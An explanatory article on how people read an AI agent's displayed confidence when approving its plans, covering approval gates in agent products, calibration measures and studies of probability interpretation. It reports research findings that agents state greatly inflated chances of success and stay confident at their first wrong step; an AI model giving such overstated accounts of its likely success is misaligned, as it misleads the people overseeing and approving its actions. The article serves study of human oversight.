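# How people read an AI agent's displayed uncertainty when deciding whether to approve its plan

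## What an approver sees, and what reading it correctly means

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, running code or editing files. Because a wrong action can cost money or destroy work, many agents first write a plan, an ordered list of proposed steps, and wait for a person to approve, edit or reject it. This pause is called an approval gate, and the person is the approver. Some interfaces add a confidence display, which is a number, word, colour or other mark that indicates to the approver how likely the AI is to be right or to succeed.

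Psychologists have long studied how people read probabilities from weather forecasters, doctors and software. A plan adds difficulties because it has several steps, any of which can fail, and the approver has to decide before any of them runs.

### How a plan reaches the approver

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research. The user types in a task. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear and then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. Each step has a title, a field for details and the name of the sub-agent that will do the work, but no field for confidence. For example, the plan for making a spreadsheet of recent papers has two steps: a web-browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent writes the file. The user can repeatedly edit the steps on the screen, ask for changes in a message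 or request a fresh plan. Execution begins only when the user presses "Accept Plan".

The plan a user approves may still change. If the Orchestrator finds midway that the plan needs replacing, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. A separate "action guard" can also pause individual actions for the user's approval. The developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling a page never does, and for a button click another language model decides whether to ask.

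The main reason to ask for approval before an agent starts is that a misunderstanding is easier to fix then than after a run of minutes or hours. Users also know things that the agent does not, for instance that only the manufacturer's site sells a certain charger. In a test on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Mozannar and colleagues found that the system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had background notes on each task. However, the simulated user was a language model, and it also helped when the agent got stuck and answered when the agent had no answer, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to plan review.

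Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans before execution, usually to add their own preferences. Five complained that plans were wordy or that steps combined several ideas. One said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how the system worked. The sample is small, and everyone in it was already familiar with agents, which if anything makes the lenient reviewer's response more telling.

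Leniency matters because agents now take too many actions in a row for anyone to approve each one, and people who see prompt after prompt start approving them without reading. People who work on human oversight therefore now treat plan review as one of several tools, which operators choose based on the task's length and stakes. Other tools include flagging irreversible actions, letting people redirect an agent midway, and having the agent show its own uncertainty. Showing uncertainty is appealing because it could help a reviewer with limited attention focus on where the agent is most likely to fail.

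### Confidence marks in current products

Plan review is common in commercial agents. In Claude Code, a coding agent, plan mode normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work under automated checks, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a plan for the company's browser agent that sets out the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will follow, with buttons for "Approve plan" and "Make changes". A newer version of the guide places that plan in the "classic" side panel, while the newer Cowork panel approves actions automatically by default. Neither description of plan review includes a confidence figure.

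Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a research plan that the user can edit before pressing "Start research". Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a coding agent whose plan the user can approve before it writes any code. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an approval policy that controls when the agent must ask before acting.

When a team gives Devin, Cognition's coding agent, a backlog of tickets (written requests for changes to software), it comments on each one with a step-by-step plan and a coloured circle showing its confidence. According to Cognition, green means that Devin can handle the ticket on its own, yellow that it has specific questions, and red that the ticket is best left to a human engineer. The display gives no percentage, and the colours work more as advice about who should do what next than as estimates of probability. A yellow ticket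 often turns green once somebody has answered the questions.

The colour can also decide whether anyone is asked to approve the plan. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the announcement that introduced the ratings, Devin waited for approval when it was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeded. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* doesn't mention the score and describes a different default, in which Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds unless the user has clicked "Wait for my approval". Teams can also set a green label to start a session that begins the work. When a green rating lets work start without approval, an undeserved green is worse than one that only misleads an approver, because it removes the person who might have caught the mistake.

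### A trip in five steps

Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon. The agent has permission to spend money, which not all agents do (Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode). It returns this plan.

1. Find a return flight that fits the conference dates (90%).
2. Buy the flight (90%).
3. Reserve a hotel within walking distance of the venue (90%).
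4. Book a transfer from the airport to the hotel (90%).
5. Enter the bookings in the calendar and send the itinerary to the office (90%).

Each figure is a step confidence, the stated probability that one step will succeed. The screen does not show a plan confidence, which is the stated probability that the whole plan will reach its goal.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether an approver should believe those figures depends on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent can have either one without the other. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the plans it marks 80% succeed. It discriminates well if it tends to give higher probabilities to plans that succeed than to plans that fail.

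The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the plans into *M* bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success rate, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of plans, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number in bin *m*, acc(*m*) the share of those plans that succeed and conf(*m*) their average stated confidence. A value of 0 means no measured gap.

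A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Now let three agents each propose 100 plans, of which 60 succeed.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Plans that succeed | ECE | AUROC |
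|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 plans, 30% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 99% on 50 plans, 90% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | 0.345 | 0.81 |

Agent A displays its average success rate for every plan, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an approver decide which plans to reject. Agent B is equally well calibrated and sorts the plans into a strong half and a weak half. Agent C sorts them exactly as well as B but overstates the success rate by 9 points in one half and 60 in the other, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.345. Someone who had watched agent C for a while could learn that a plan it rates at "90%" will probably fail, but a newcomer would approve nearly everything.

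A low ECE can also come from the choice of bins. Suppose an agent marks half its plans 60% and all of those succeed, and marks the other half 100% and only 60% of those succeed. If all the plans go in one bin, the average confidence and the success rate are both 80%, so the ECE is 0. The ECE rises to 0.4 if each mark has its own bin. The agent also ranks the plans in the wrong order, since those it marked lower succeeded more often.

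Cognition's evidence for its colours concerns discrimination, or how well they separate work likely to succeed from work likely to fail. Cognition reports that sessions with a green score were twice as likely to lead to a merged pull request (a code change that the team accepted) as those with a red score. That ratio would fit success rates of 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%. The announcement gives neither the rates nor the number of sessions behind the ratio, so a developer who sees green knows that the work is more likely to be merged than red work, but not how often green work fails.

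The Lisbon plan has the opposite defect. Its 90% marks may be perfectly calibrated, with nine in ten such steps succeeding over many trips. But all five marks are identical, so they don't help an approver who has time to check only one step decide which to check. To direct limited attention, the marks must also discriminate between steps that are more and less likely to fail.

### Three tests of a correct reading

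An approver can misread or misuse even a good uncertainty estimate. Reading it correctly means knowing which event the number refers to, forming a belief that fits the number, and acting in a way that fits both that belief and the stakes.

An approver first has to know which event a percentage refers to. "Buy the flight (90%)" could refer to the payment going through, the purchase of the right ticket, or the agent having understood what the employee wanted. A payment can go through smoothly for a flight on the wrong day. The event is even harder to identify when a step bundles several actions, which some Magentic-UI users complained about. The fifth step in the Lisbon plan covers a calendar entry and a message, and if only the message fails, it is unclear whether the step has succeeded. An approver who reads the column of 90s as the chance that the whole trip will work out has mistaken the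 event, however sensibly she reasons afterwards.

Another approver may know that each 90% figure covers one step and still feel about 90% sure of the whole trip. He understands what the figures refer to but is too confident, because the chance that all five steps succeed is only about 59% if they succeed or fail independently. Rounding 90% up to "certain" is the same kind of mistake. An approver can also read a figure correctly without accepting it. Agents are often overconfident, and an approver who knows that this agent's "90%" steps succeed seven times in ten should be 70% confident in each one.

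Whether to approve depends on what failure would cost as well as on how likely the approver thinks success is. If the flight and hotel allow free cancellation, approving at 59% may be reasonable. If the fare is €900 and non-refundable, the same belief is a reason to check the dates first or ask the agent to hold the seat. An approver who believes 59%, knows that the fare is non-refundable and clicks "approve" because a meeting is about to start has understood the display but failed to act on it. She has overlooked the approval threshold, which is the probability of success above which approving is better than rejecting, given the stakes.

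This last kind of failure can happen without a confidence display. One participant in the study by Mozannar and colleagues noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices away from the official website, said this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. Both let a flaw they had noticed pass, but only the recipe user gave a reason related to the stakes.

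Approvals alone are therefore poor evidence of how people read a display. If everything is refundable, the man who felt 90% sure of the Lisbon trip makes the right choice, but only by luck. Someone who reads every figure correctly and approves a long run of refundable plans at 59% will still see about 41 in every 100 fail. An experiment that scores each decision against the outcome would count those 41 approvals as overreliance, which means accepting an AI's plan when it is wrong. It would also count a careful refusal of a non-refundable plan that would have worked as underreliance, which means rejecting an AI's plan when it is right. To find out where a reading went wrong, a researcher has to record people's decisions and also ask them what they think the number refers to and how likely they think success is.

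## What an agent's confidence is worth before the plan runs

The 90% marks in the Lisbon plan could have come from several procedures, and they could describe different events. Both the procedure and the event affect how far an approver should rely on the marks. Researchers have tested such figures mostly on coding, web search and simulated household tasks, where they can check whether the agent succeeded. The results are discouraging for anyone who has to decide whether to approve a plan before the agent starts.

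### How the figure is produced

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to prompt the model to write one in its output, which is called verbalised confidence. The prompt includes the request and a record of anything the model has done so far. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, required a small agent to give a whole number from 0 to 100 after every action for the chance that the attempt would succeed. When the number was missing or malformed, the software recorded 50%. Before training, the agent produced a properly formatted number in only 8% of samples from a simulated shopping site, so most of the figures recorded there were placeholders.

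Asking a model how confident it is requires only its text output, so the method works with commercial models whose internals are closed. In their review of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report that the stated numbers tend to be high and round, and that training on human preferences may reinforce this tendency. They also point out that a model produces its stated confidence much as it produces its explanations, which can be plausible without reflecting how it reached an answer.

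Developers who can see a model's token probabilities (the chance it assigned to each word or piece of a word) can compute a confidence score from those instead. The score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the plan will succeed. An agent with two equally good ways to book a hotel may look uncertain even though either would work.

A separate model, called a critic, can also judge what the agent proposes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, built one for agents that use websites, phones and command lines. The critic receives the task, a summary of the current state, the earlier steps with the scores it gave them, and the proposed action. It also receives records of similar past actions, half of them productive and half unproductive, and a warning if the proposed action repeats a recent one. It then estimates the probability,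 from 0 to 1, that the action will advance the task. The records come from finished tasks in which another language model has labeled each step.

Zeng and colleagues tested three critic models on four benchmarks. The critic's AUROC, the chance that it scores a success above a failure, ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Its ECE, the average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate, ranged from 0.16 to 0.32. Simply asking the same models for a confidence score gave AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.76 and ECEs from 0.22 to 0.73. The past records helped, although the test relied on rules that only approximate whether a step was productive.

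This kind of critic is better suited to scoring a single action before approval than a whole plan. It can score a flight purchase with the fare already on the screen, but when an approver reviews the Lisbon plan, the agent has not yet found a flight. The critic would have to score the later steps without knowing the circumstances in which the agent will take them.

Developers can also run the same task several times and measure how far the results agree, for example by the share of runs that end in the same answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used eight runs per task, and the better agreement scores reached AUROCs of around 0.8. But all eight runs had to finish before the scores could be calculated. This makes the method impractical for a task such as buying a flight, which an agent can't complete eight times just to find out whether it is likely to buy the right one.

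Sampling eight plans without running them would avoid that problem, but someone then has to define when two plans agree. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while identical requests to an online service may return different results once something has changed. Agreement also doesn't show that the plans are right, since all eight could assume the same wrong conference dates.

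### Two events behind one percentage

The critic built by Zeng and colleagues estimates the probability that a step is productive. Hathidara asked for a different quantity, the probability that the whole task will finally succeed given the history so far:

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

*c<sub>t</sub>* is the confidence stated at step *t*, *Y* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent has seen and done up to that point. When an approver reviews a plan, this history contains only the request and whatever the agent read while planning. The plan's confidence is an estimate of the probability that the task will succeed, given that history.

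A "90%" beside a step could mean the chance that the step succeeds or the chance that the whole plan does, and the two can differ widely. Checking hotels near the venue may be almost certain to produce useful information even if most of them are probably full, so the agent's confidence could reasonably be 95% for the step but 40% for the trip. A first search for flights may well find nothing suitable, but if the agent can easily try other airports, its confidence could be 30% for the step and 85% for the trip. Hathidara preferred final success as the target because many tasks have several valid routes, which leaves no clear standard for a correct step.

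The two figures can also be wrong in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues collected both at every step while small models attempted ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the step figures were too low at all 50 steps, and by 31 percentage points over the last ten. Over those ten steps, the forecasts of final success were 42 points too high. Someone who saw that the step figures were too low and raised the forecasts to compensate would have made the forecasts less accurate.

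The step figures, though low, also failed to identify the model's mistakes. At the first wrong step of a run, the model's stated confidence in the action averaged 86%, and only one in ten of those runs went on to succeed. For an approver who hopes a low figure will show which step to check, this is a more serious fault than a general bias, which a developer could correct. Even if the step figures were perfectly calibrated, multiplying them might not give a calibrated figure for the plan.

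### Predicting success before a coding agent starts

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of confidence before a run. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. For each of three models, one agent wrote the code change and another agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the change would work.

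Before the work began, the estimating agent had the task description and could read the existing code, but could not run or edit anything. In other conditions, it saw the work a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or reviewed the finished change. In a variant of the final review, it was told to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets. Some averages were calculated by adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate, so they may be off by a point.

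| Model | Tasks solved | Before starting | Ordinary review | Review that searches for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The paper's headline comparison, a predicted success rate of 77% against an actual rate of 22%, uses the estimates Gemini gave when reviewing finished code. Gemini's estimates at the start averaged 99%, so an approver at that point would have seen an even more inflated figure. An average that high leaves almost no room for the estimates to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for tasks that succeeded were below 30%.

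With all three models, estimates made before starting ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer had the finished code. But the differences are not statistically significant, and the reviews themselves ranked the tasks poorly. The 95% intervals for the early estimates run from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so those estimates may be no better than guessing.

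Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. One task required adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name the underlying software used for the setting. After seeing a sensible-looking change, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the change failed. This is a single chosen example, and the estimating agent never saw a written plan. But if tidy code can inflate a model's estimate, a tidy plan might too, and confidence in a plan could then be less reliable than the figures in the table.

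Searching for bugs gave the best calibration with every model, but the ECE was still between 0.24 and 0.53. It lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for correct and incorrect code, which made them less inflated but no more useful for telling the two apart. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for incorrect code, but again the difference was not statistically significant. The method also needs a finished change to inspect. A model could search a plan for flaws instead, but this experiment gives no evidence of how well that would work.

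Asking several models for a second opinion would not have protected an approver either. Before the work began, the three models' estimates of a task's chance of success fell on the same side of 50% in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Early confidence in long research tasks

*Last Step Matters* appears to contradict the finding that early estimates discriminate better, since it concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure. Li and colleagues gave five open-weight models difficult research questions from three benchmarks. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per question, and stated their confidence at every step. Their final stated confidence discriminated well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 (range 0.74 to 0.92). Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60, and nine tenths of the way through, none reached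 0.70.

The main prompt asked agents how likely the next search or page visit was to produce useful information, but Li and colleagues scored the estimates against whether the final answer was correct. That mismatch alone could explain the weak early results. They therefore tested one of the models with two other prompts, both asking for the chance that the current approach would lead to the correct final answer. The results were still weak early and much stronger at the end.

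Their explanation is that research agents often change direction. One question asked for a former headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth, which combined the clues, led it to the right man. The low confidence applied to searches that the agent was about to abandon. On BrowseComp, the source of this question, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Confidence was barely related to the final result before the last change of direction and moderately related afterwards, for easy, medium and hard questions alike.

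Halfway through their runs, the agents were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. A warning at that point whenever confidence was below 90% would have caught 96% of the failures, but mainly because it would have flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both found early estimates to be weak predictors. Kaddour and colleagues asked once, before any work, about the success of the whole task, and got AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.64. Li and colleagues asked repeatedly after the work had begun, and got averages of no more than 0.60 up to the halfway point. Their conclusions differ because Kaddour and colleagues found that early estimates discriminate better than a poor review of finished code, while Li and colleagues judged them unable to predict failure by comparison with a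 good estimate at the end of a research task.

Confidence at the end was much better in these research tasks than in the coding experiment. The kind of task can't be the whole reason, because Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks and found AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. A research agent that has found a man who matches every clue has evidence that it lacked at the start. The reviewer in the coding experiment could read the finished code but not run it, and it was a separate agent that had not done the work. Either difference might matter, and neither experiment separates their effects.

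The results for coding also differ partway through a task. Halfway through the command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. They suggest that early confidence is more informative in these tasks because commands change files, which makes it harder to abandon an approach. At the same stage, Kaddour and colleagues found only 0.51 to 0.64. The models, tasks and ways of asking all differed, so it is unclear which result would hold for another coding agent. An approver who decides before the first step can't use confidence measured halfway through.

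### How much the results vary between agents

Lin and colleagues also had two larger models answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. With the household tasks, this let them compare forecasts of success with results for four combinations of model and task. Late in a run, the forecasts were too high in all four, by between 29 and 83 points. Early forecasts were too low in two combinations and too high in the other two. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step of the HotpotQA questions, and Qwen3.5-9B's were 12 points too low over the first ten steps of the household tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 25 points too high early in the HotpotQA runs, and Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high early in the household runs.

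Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the models in the coding experiment, answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B. But its forecasts were worse calibrated, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.13. A more capable agent's forecasts may therefore need a larger correction.

On the household tasks, the forecasts were poor at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53 and Llama-3.1-8B's had 0.29, so Llama's higher confidence tended to accompany failure. These scores pool steps from whole runs and may not apply to the first step. The number of steps taken so far was a much better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77, because failing runs tended to last longer. The step count can't help before a plan runs, because it is zero for every task.

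Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. Hathidara rewarded a small agent for stating figures close to the eventual outcome, and its AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85 across three simulated environments. Part of this reflected how far a run had progressed and how much the agent had written. With those influences removed, the trained scores were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. In another experiment, with a live agent, most of the early improvement came from recognising which tasks were hard. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was more difficult. So if an approver rejects the Lisbon plan, asks for another and sees the figure rise from 75% to 85%, the increase is weak evidence that the new plan is better.

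The table brings together the AUROCs from these experiments.

| When the agent or critic gives the figure | Tasks | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Coding | 0.53–0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Just before each action, for that step only | Web, phone and command line | 0.64–0.78 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Halfway through | Research questions | 0.60 at most, on average | Li and colleagues |
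| Halfway through | Command line | 0.66–0.78 | Li and colleagues |
| At every step, pooled | Household tasks | 0.29 and 0.53 | Lin and colleagues |
| At every step, pooled, after training | Three simulated environments | 0.68–0.85 | Hathidara |
| After the run, ordinary review | Coding | 0.51–0.58 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| After the run | Research questions | 0.74–0.92 | Li and colleagues |
| After the run | Command line | 0.79–0.87 | Li and colleagues |

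Scores of 0.85 and above come only from agents that had already finished the task or from an agent trained in the environment where it was tested. A developer who uses one of these scores to support an agent's confidence in its plan is relying on a result from an easier problem.

### From a benchmark to one person's tasks

An agent's confidence figures can be calibrated across a large set of trips and still be wrong for a particular employee, because calibration depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose the set contains 100 plans marked 80%. Half are for simple trips, and 48 of those succeed. The other half involve visas or group bookings, and 32 of those succeed. The mark is perfectly calibrated across the set, since 80 of the 100 plans succeed. But if an employee arranges only trips that involve visas or group bookings, about 64% of her plans marked 80% will succeed.

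If a user's tasks are harder across the board, Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error under a simple assumption, which is that successful plans still receive the same spread of marks as before, and so do failed ones. The odds of success at any given mark then change in proportion to the overall odds:

$$\text{user's odds at this mark} = \text{benchmark odds at this mark} \times \frac{\text{user's overall odds}}{\text{benchmark's overall odds}}$$

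Suppose 60% of the benchmark's tasks succeed (odds of 1.5) but only 30% of the user's do (odds of about 0.43). A displayed confidence of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 on the benchmark. For this user, the odds are 4 × 0.43 / 1.5, or about 1.14, which is a probability of 53%.

Success can also mean something different in a benchmark than in real use. A benchmark counts a task as done when it passes a fixed check. An employee booking a trip may also care that the hotel is quiet or that her employer will reimburse the fare, and an agent that doesn't know this can't take it into account.

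Developers often correct inflated figures by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to observed success. Lin and colleagues explain that this normally requires past cases similar to those the agent will face in use. The correction can also produce a good calibration score without a useful signal. When they fitted such a curve to the Llama-3.1-8B forecasts, the calibration error fell from 0.65 to almost zero because nearly every step received the same figure. Agent A in the earlier example has the same defect.

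A single user will struggle to notice the problem from experience. If "80%" is exactly right for her trips, she should expect about 16 successes in 20, but anything from 12 to 19 would be unremarkable. Those results would also be common if the true rate were 70%. Zeng and colleagues' critic partly remedies this by collecting records from the tasks an agent actually performs. But its collection starts empty, and its labels come from a language model's judgement of what went well.

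People who take an agent's stated confidence literally can lose time even if their rule for approving plans is sensible. If a programmer saves two hours when a code change works and loses three when it fails, she gains time on average by approving changes with more than a 60% chance of success. At Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99%, she would expect to gain 1.95 hours per task. At its actual success rate of 22%, she would lose an average of 1.9. Halving every estimate would not reliably fix this. It would bring GPT-5.2-Codex's average down to the correct 35%, but leave Gemini 3 Pro's at about 50% and make the Qwen models' pessimistic early forecasts worse. The programmer could judge the next task better from a record of 22 successes in 100 similar tasks than from the agent's 99% estimate.

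## What people think the number refers to

An approver can correct an inflated figure only if she knows what it describes. Studies of chatbots and weather forecasts suggest that people often disagree about what a percentage refers to.

### Confidence in a chatbot's answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with marks such as "high confidence" or "85%" next to the answers, and explained what they thought the marks meant.

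All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what that meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, the share that came from the cited source, or the extent to which sources agreed. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

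These differences can affect how many errors people expect and whether they look for them. Suppose the chatbot lists ten side effects and marks the list 85%. Someone who takes this as the probability that the whole list is correct should expect a 15% chance of at least one error. Someone who takes it as the share of items that are correct should expect one or two errors. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the list may not look for errors.

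Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is. Some of the mock-ups also contained hints that may have led people to think the rating was about sources. One included a statement that reliable sources agreed, and another included an explanation that the rating depended on the quality of the sources.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, and 59% said the same for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer.

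In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a gardening, physics or medical question, correctly or incorrectly. Some answers had no mark. Others had a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.77 to answers with high-confidence marks and 3.62 to those with low-confidence marks. The gap was not significantly different for percentages than for the other confidence marks. If everyone had read 30% as the chance that the answer was correct, the gap for percentages would probably have been much larger. People may have understood the figure differently, or given it little weight because the answer looked plausible. We can't tell which from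 this experiment, because Warren and colleagues didn't ask these participants what the marks meant.

People initially trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed a percentage than when it showed a confidence label or source icons. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, which of these it showed no longer made a significant difference to their trust. On another five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Someone approving an agent's plan doesn't get this feedback until the plan has run.

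### A 30% chance of rain

People have had far longer to learn what a chance of rain means than what an AI agent's displayed uncertainty means. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities whether that forecast is best interpreted as rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last is the standard meaning. In similar weather conditions, at least a minimum amount of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

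| City | People | When mass media began giving chances of rain | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Not yet (websites only) | Time |
| Athens | 108 | Not yet | Time |

About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the standard meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities. Explaining the figure in their own words, a few people in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Some in Amsterdam thought it referred to the amount of rain.

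These answers resemble the interviewees' readings of chatbot confidence. Reading the forecast figure as a share of meteorologists is like reading a chatbot's confidence as agreement among sources. Reading the figure as a share of the day or region is like reading confidence as the share of an answer that is accurate, because both readings treat a chance that something will happen as certainty that it will happen in part.

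People who had seen chance-of-rain forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the standard meaning, but the correlation was only 0.2. Using an agent every day may not teach an approver what its percentages mean either.

The survey may have exaggerated the confusion, because "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase. Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota tested this in *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018). They asked 92 Americans to rate several interpretations, and the "days like tomorrow" wording came out as the hardest to understand and the least correct. They then gave 114 others a different correct option, 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning a set of computer simulations. Of those who chose one of the interpretations offered, 67% chose the new wording, compared with 53% for the old wording in an earlier study.

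Part of that improvement may not be real. In a pilot study, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to forecasters, and the main study had no separate option for that misreading. When asked more directly what was uncertain, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all, but about a quarter still thought that rain was certain and only its place or duration was in doubt.

In *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (2020), Ripberger, Bell and colleagues reviewed 327 studies, mostly about forecasts and other risks. They concluded that the public can understand probabilities, but forecasters need to explain clearly which event a probability refers to.

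### The reference class problem

A probability can be expressed as a frequency among similar cases, but any single event belongs to many groups of cases. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, give the example of estimating Joe Biden's chance of re-election in 2024. One could compare him with presidents born in Pennsylvania or with heads of state who had governed during a pandemic, and the re-election rates might differ.

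Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems. Many patients understood the percentage but applied it to their own sexual encounters, thinking that something would go wrong in 30–50% of them.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) contrasts theories that treat probability as a property of groups with theories that apply it to individual events. For example, a forecaster's 30% chance of rain could express her personal degree of belief about tomorrow, meaning she would value three dollars for certain as much as ten dollars if it rains. Even so, Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that checking a forecaster's accuracy requires many forecasts. Dawid also concludes that an individual's risk depends on the information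 used to assess it. Two agents could therefore reasonably give different figures for the same flight purchase if only one has seen the fares.

People often supply a missing comparison without noticing. Tessler and Goodman asked 837 people to say what the comparison was in statements such as one calling a basketball player tall. People inferred it from what would be worth mentioning, so a "tall" basketball player is probably tall for a person, while a "short" one is probably short for a basketball player. The experiment was about adjectives, but approvers may fill in the meaning of a percentage just as automatically.

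The reader also needs to know exactly which event the number refers to. Someone who knows that a 30% chance of rain refers to days like tomorrow can still be wrong about what has to happen on those days. Murphy and colleagues (1980), whose work Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, surveyed 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, about what a rain forecast's percentage means. 56% thought it meant the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, while 39% correctly chose the chance of rain at any one point in it. Only 3% chose the share of time it would rain, and 3% the share of the area.

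### What "90%" beside a plan step could mean

In the Lisbon plan, "Buy the flight (90%)" could refer to at least four events:

- buying the flight is the right thing to do at that point;
- the purchase goes through without an error;
- the flight is one that the employee wants;
- the whole trip is arranged successfully.

Some developers ask models how confident they are about the next step, and others ask about the final result. One of the four events can easily happen without another, as these cases show.

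| What happens | Right step? | No error? | Flight she wants? | Trip succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight lands after the talk she is due to give | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The payment fails, but the agent books the same flight on another site | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent buys the flight too early, but her employer approves the trip the next day | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent buys a suitable flight, but then finds no available hotel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

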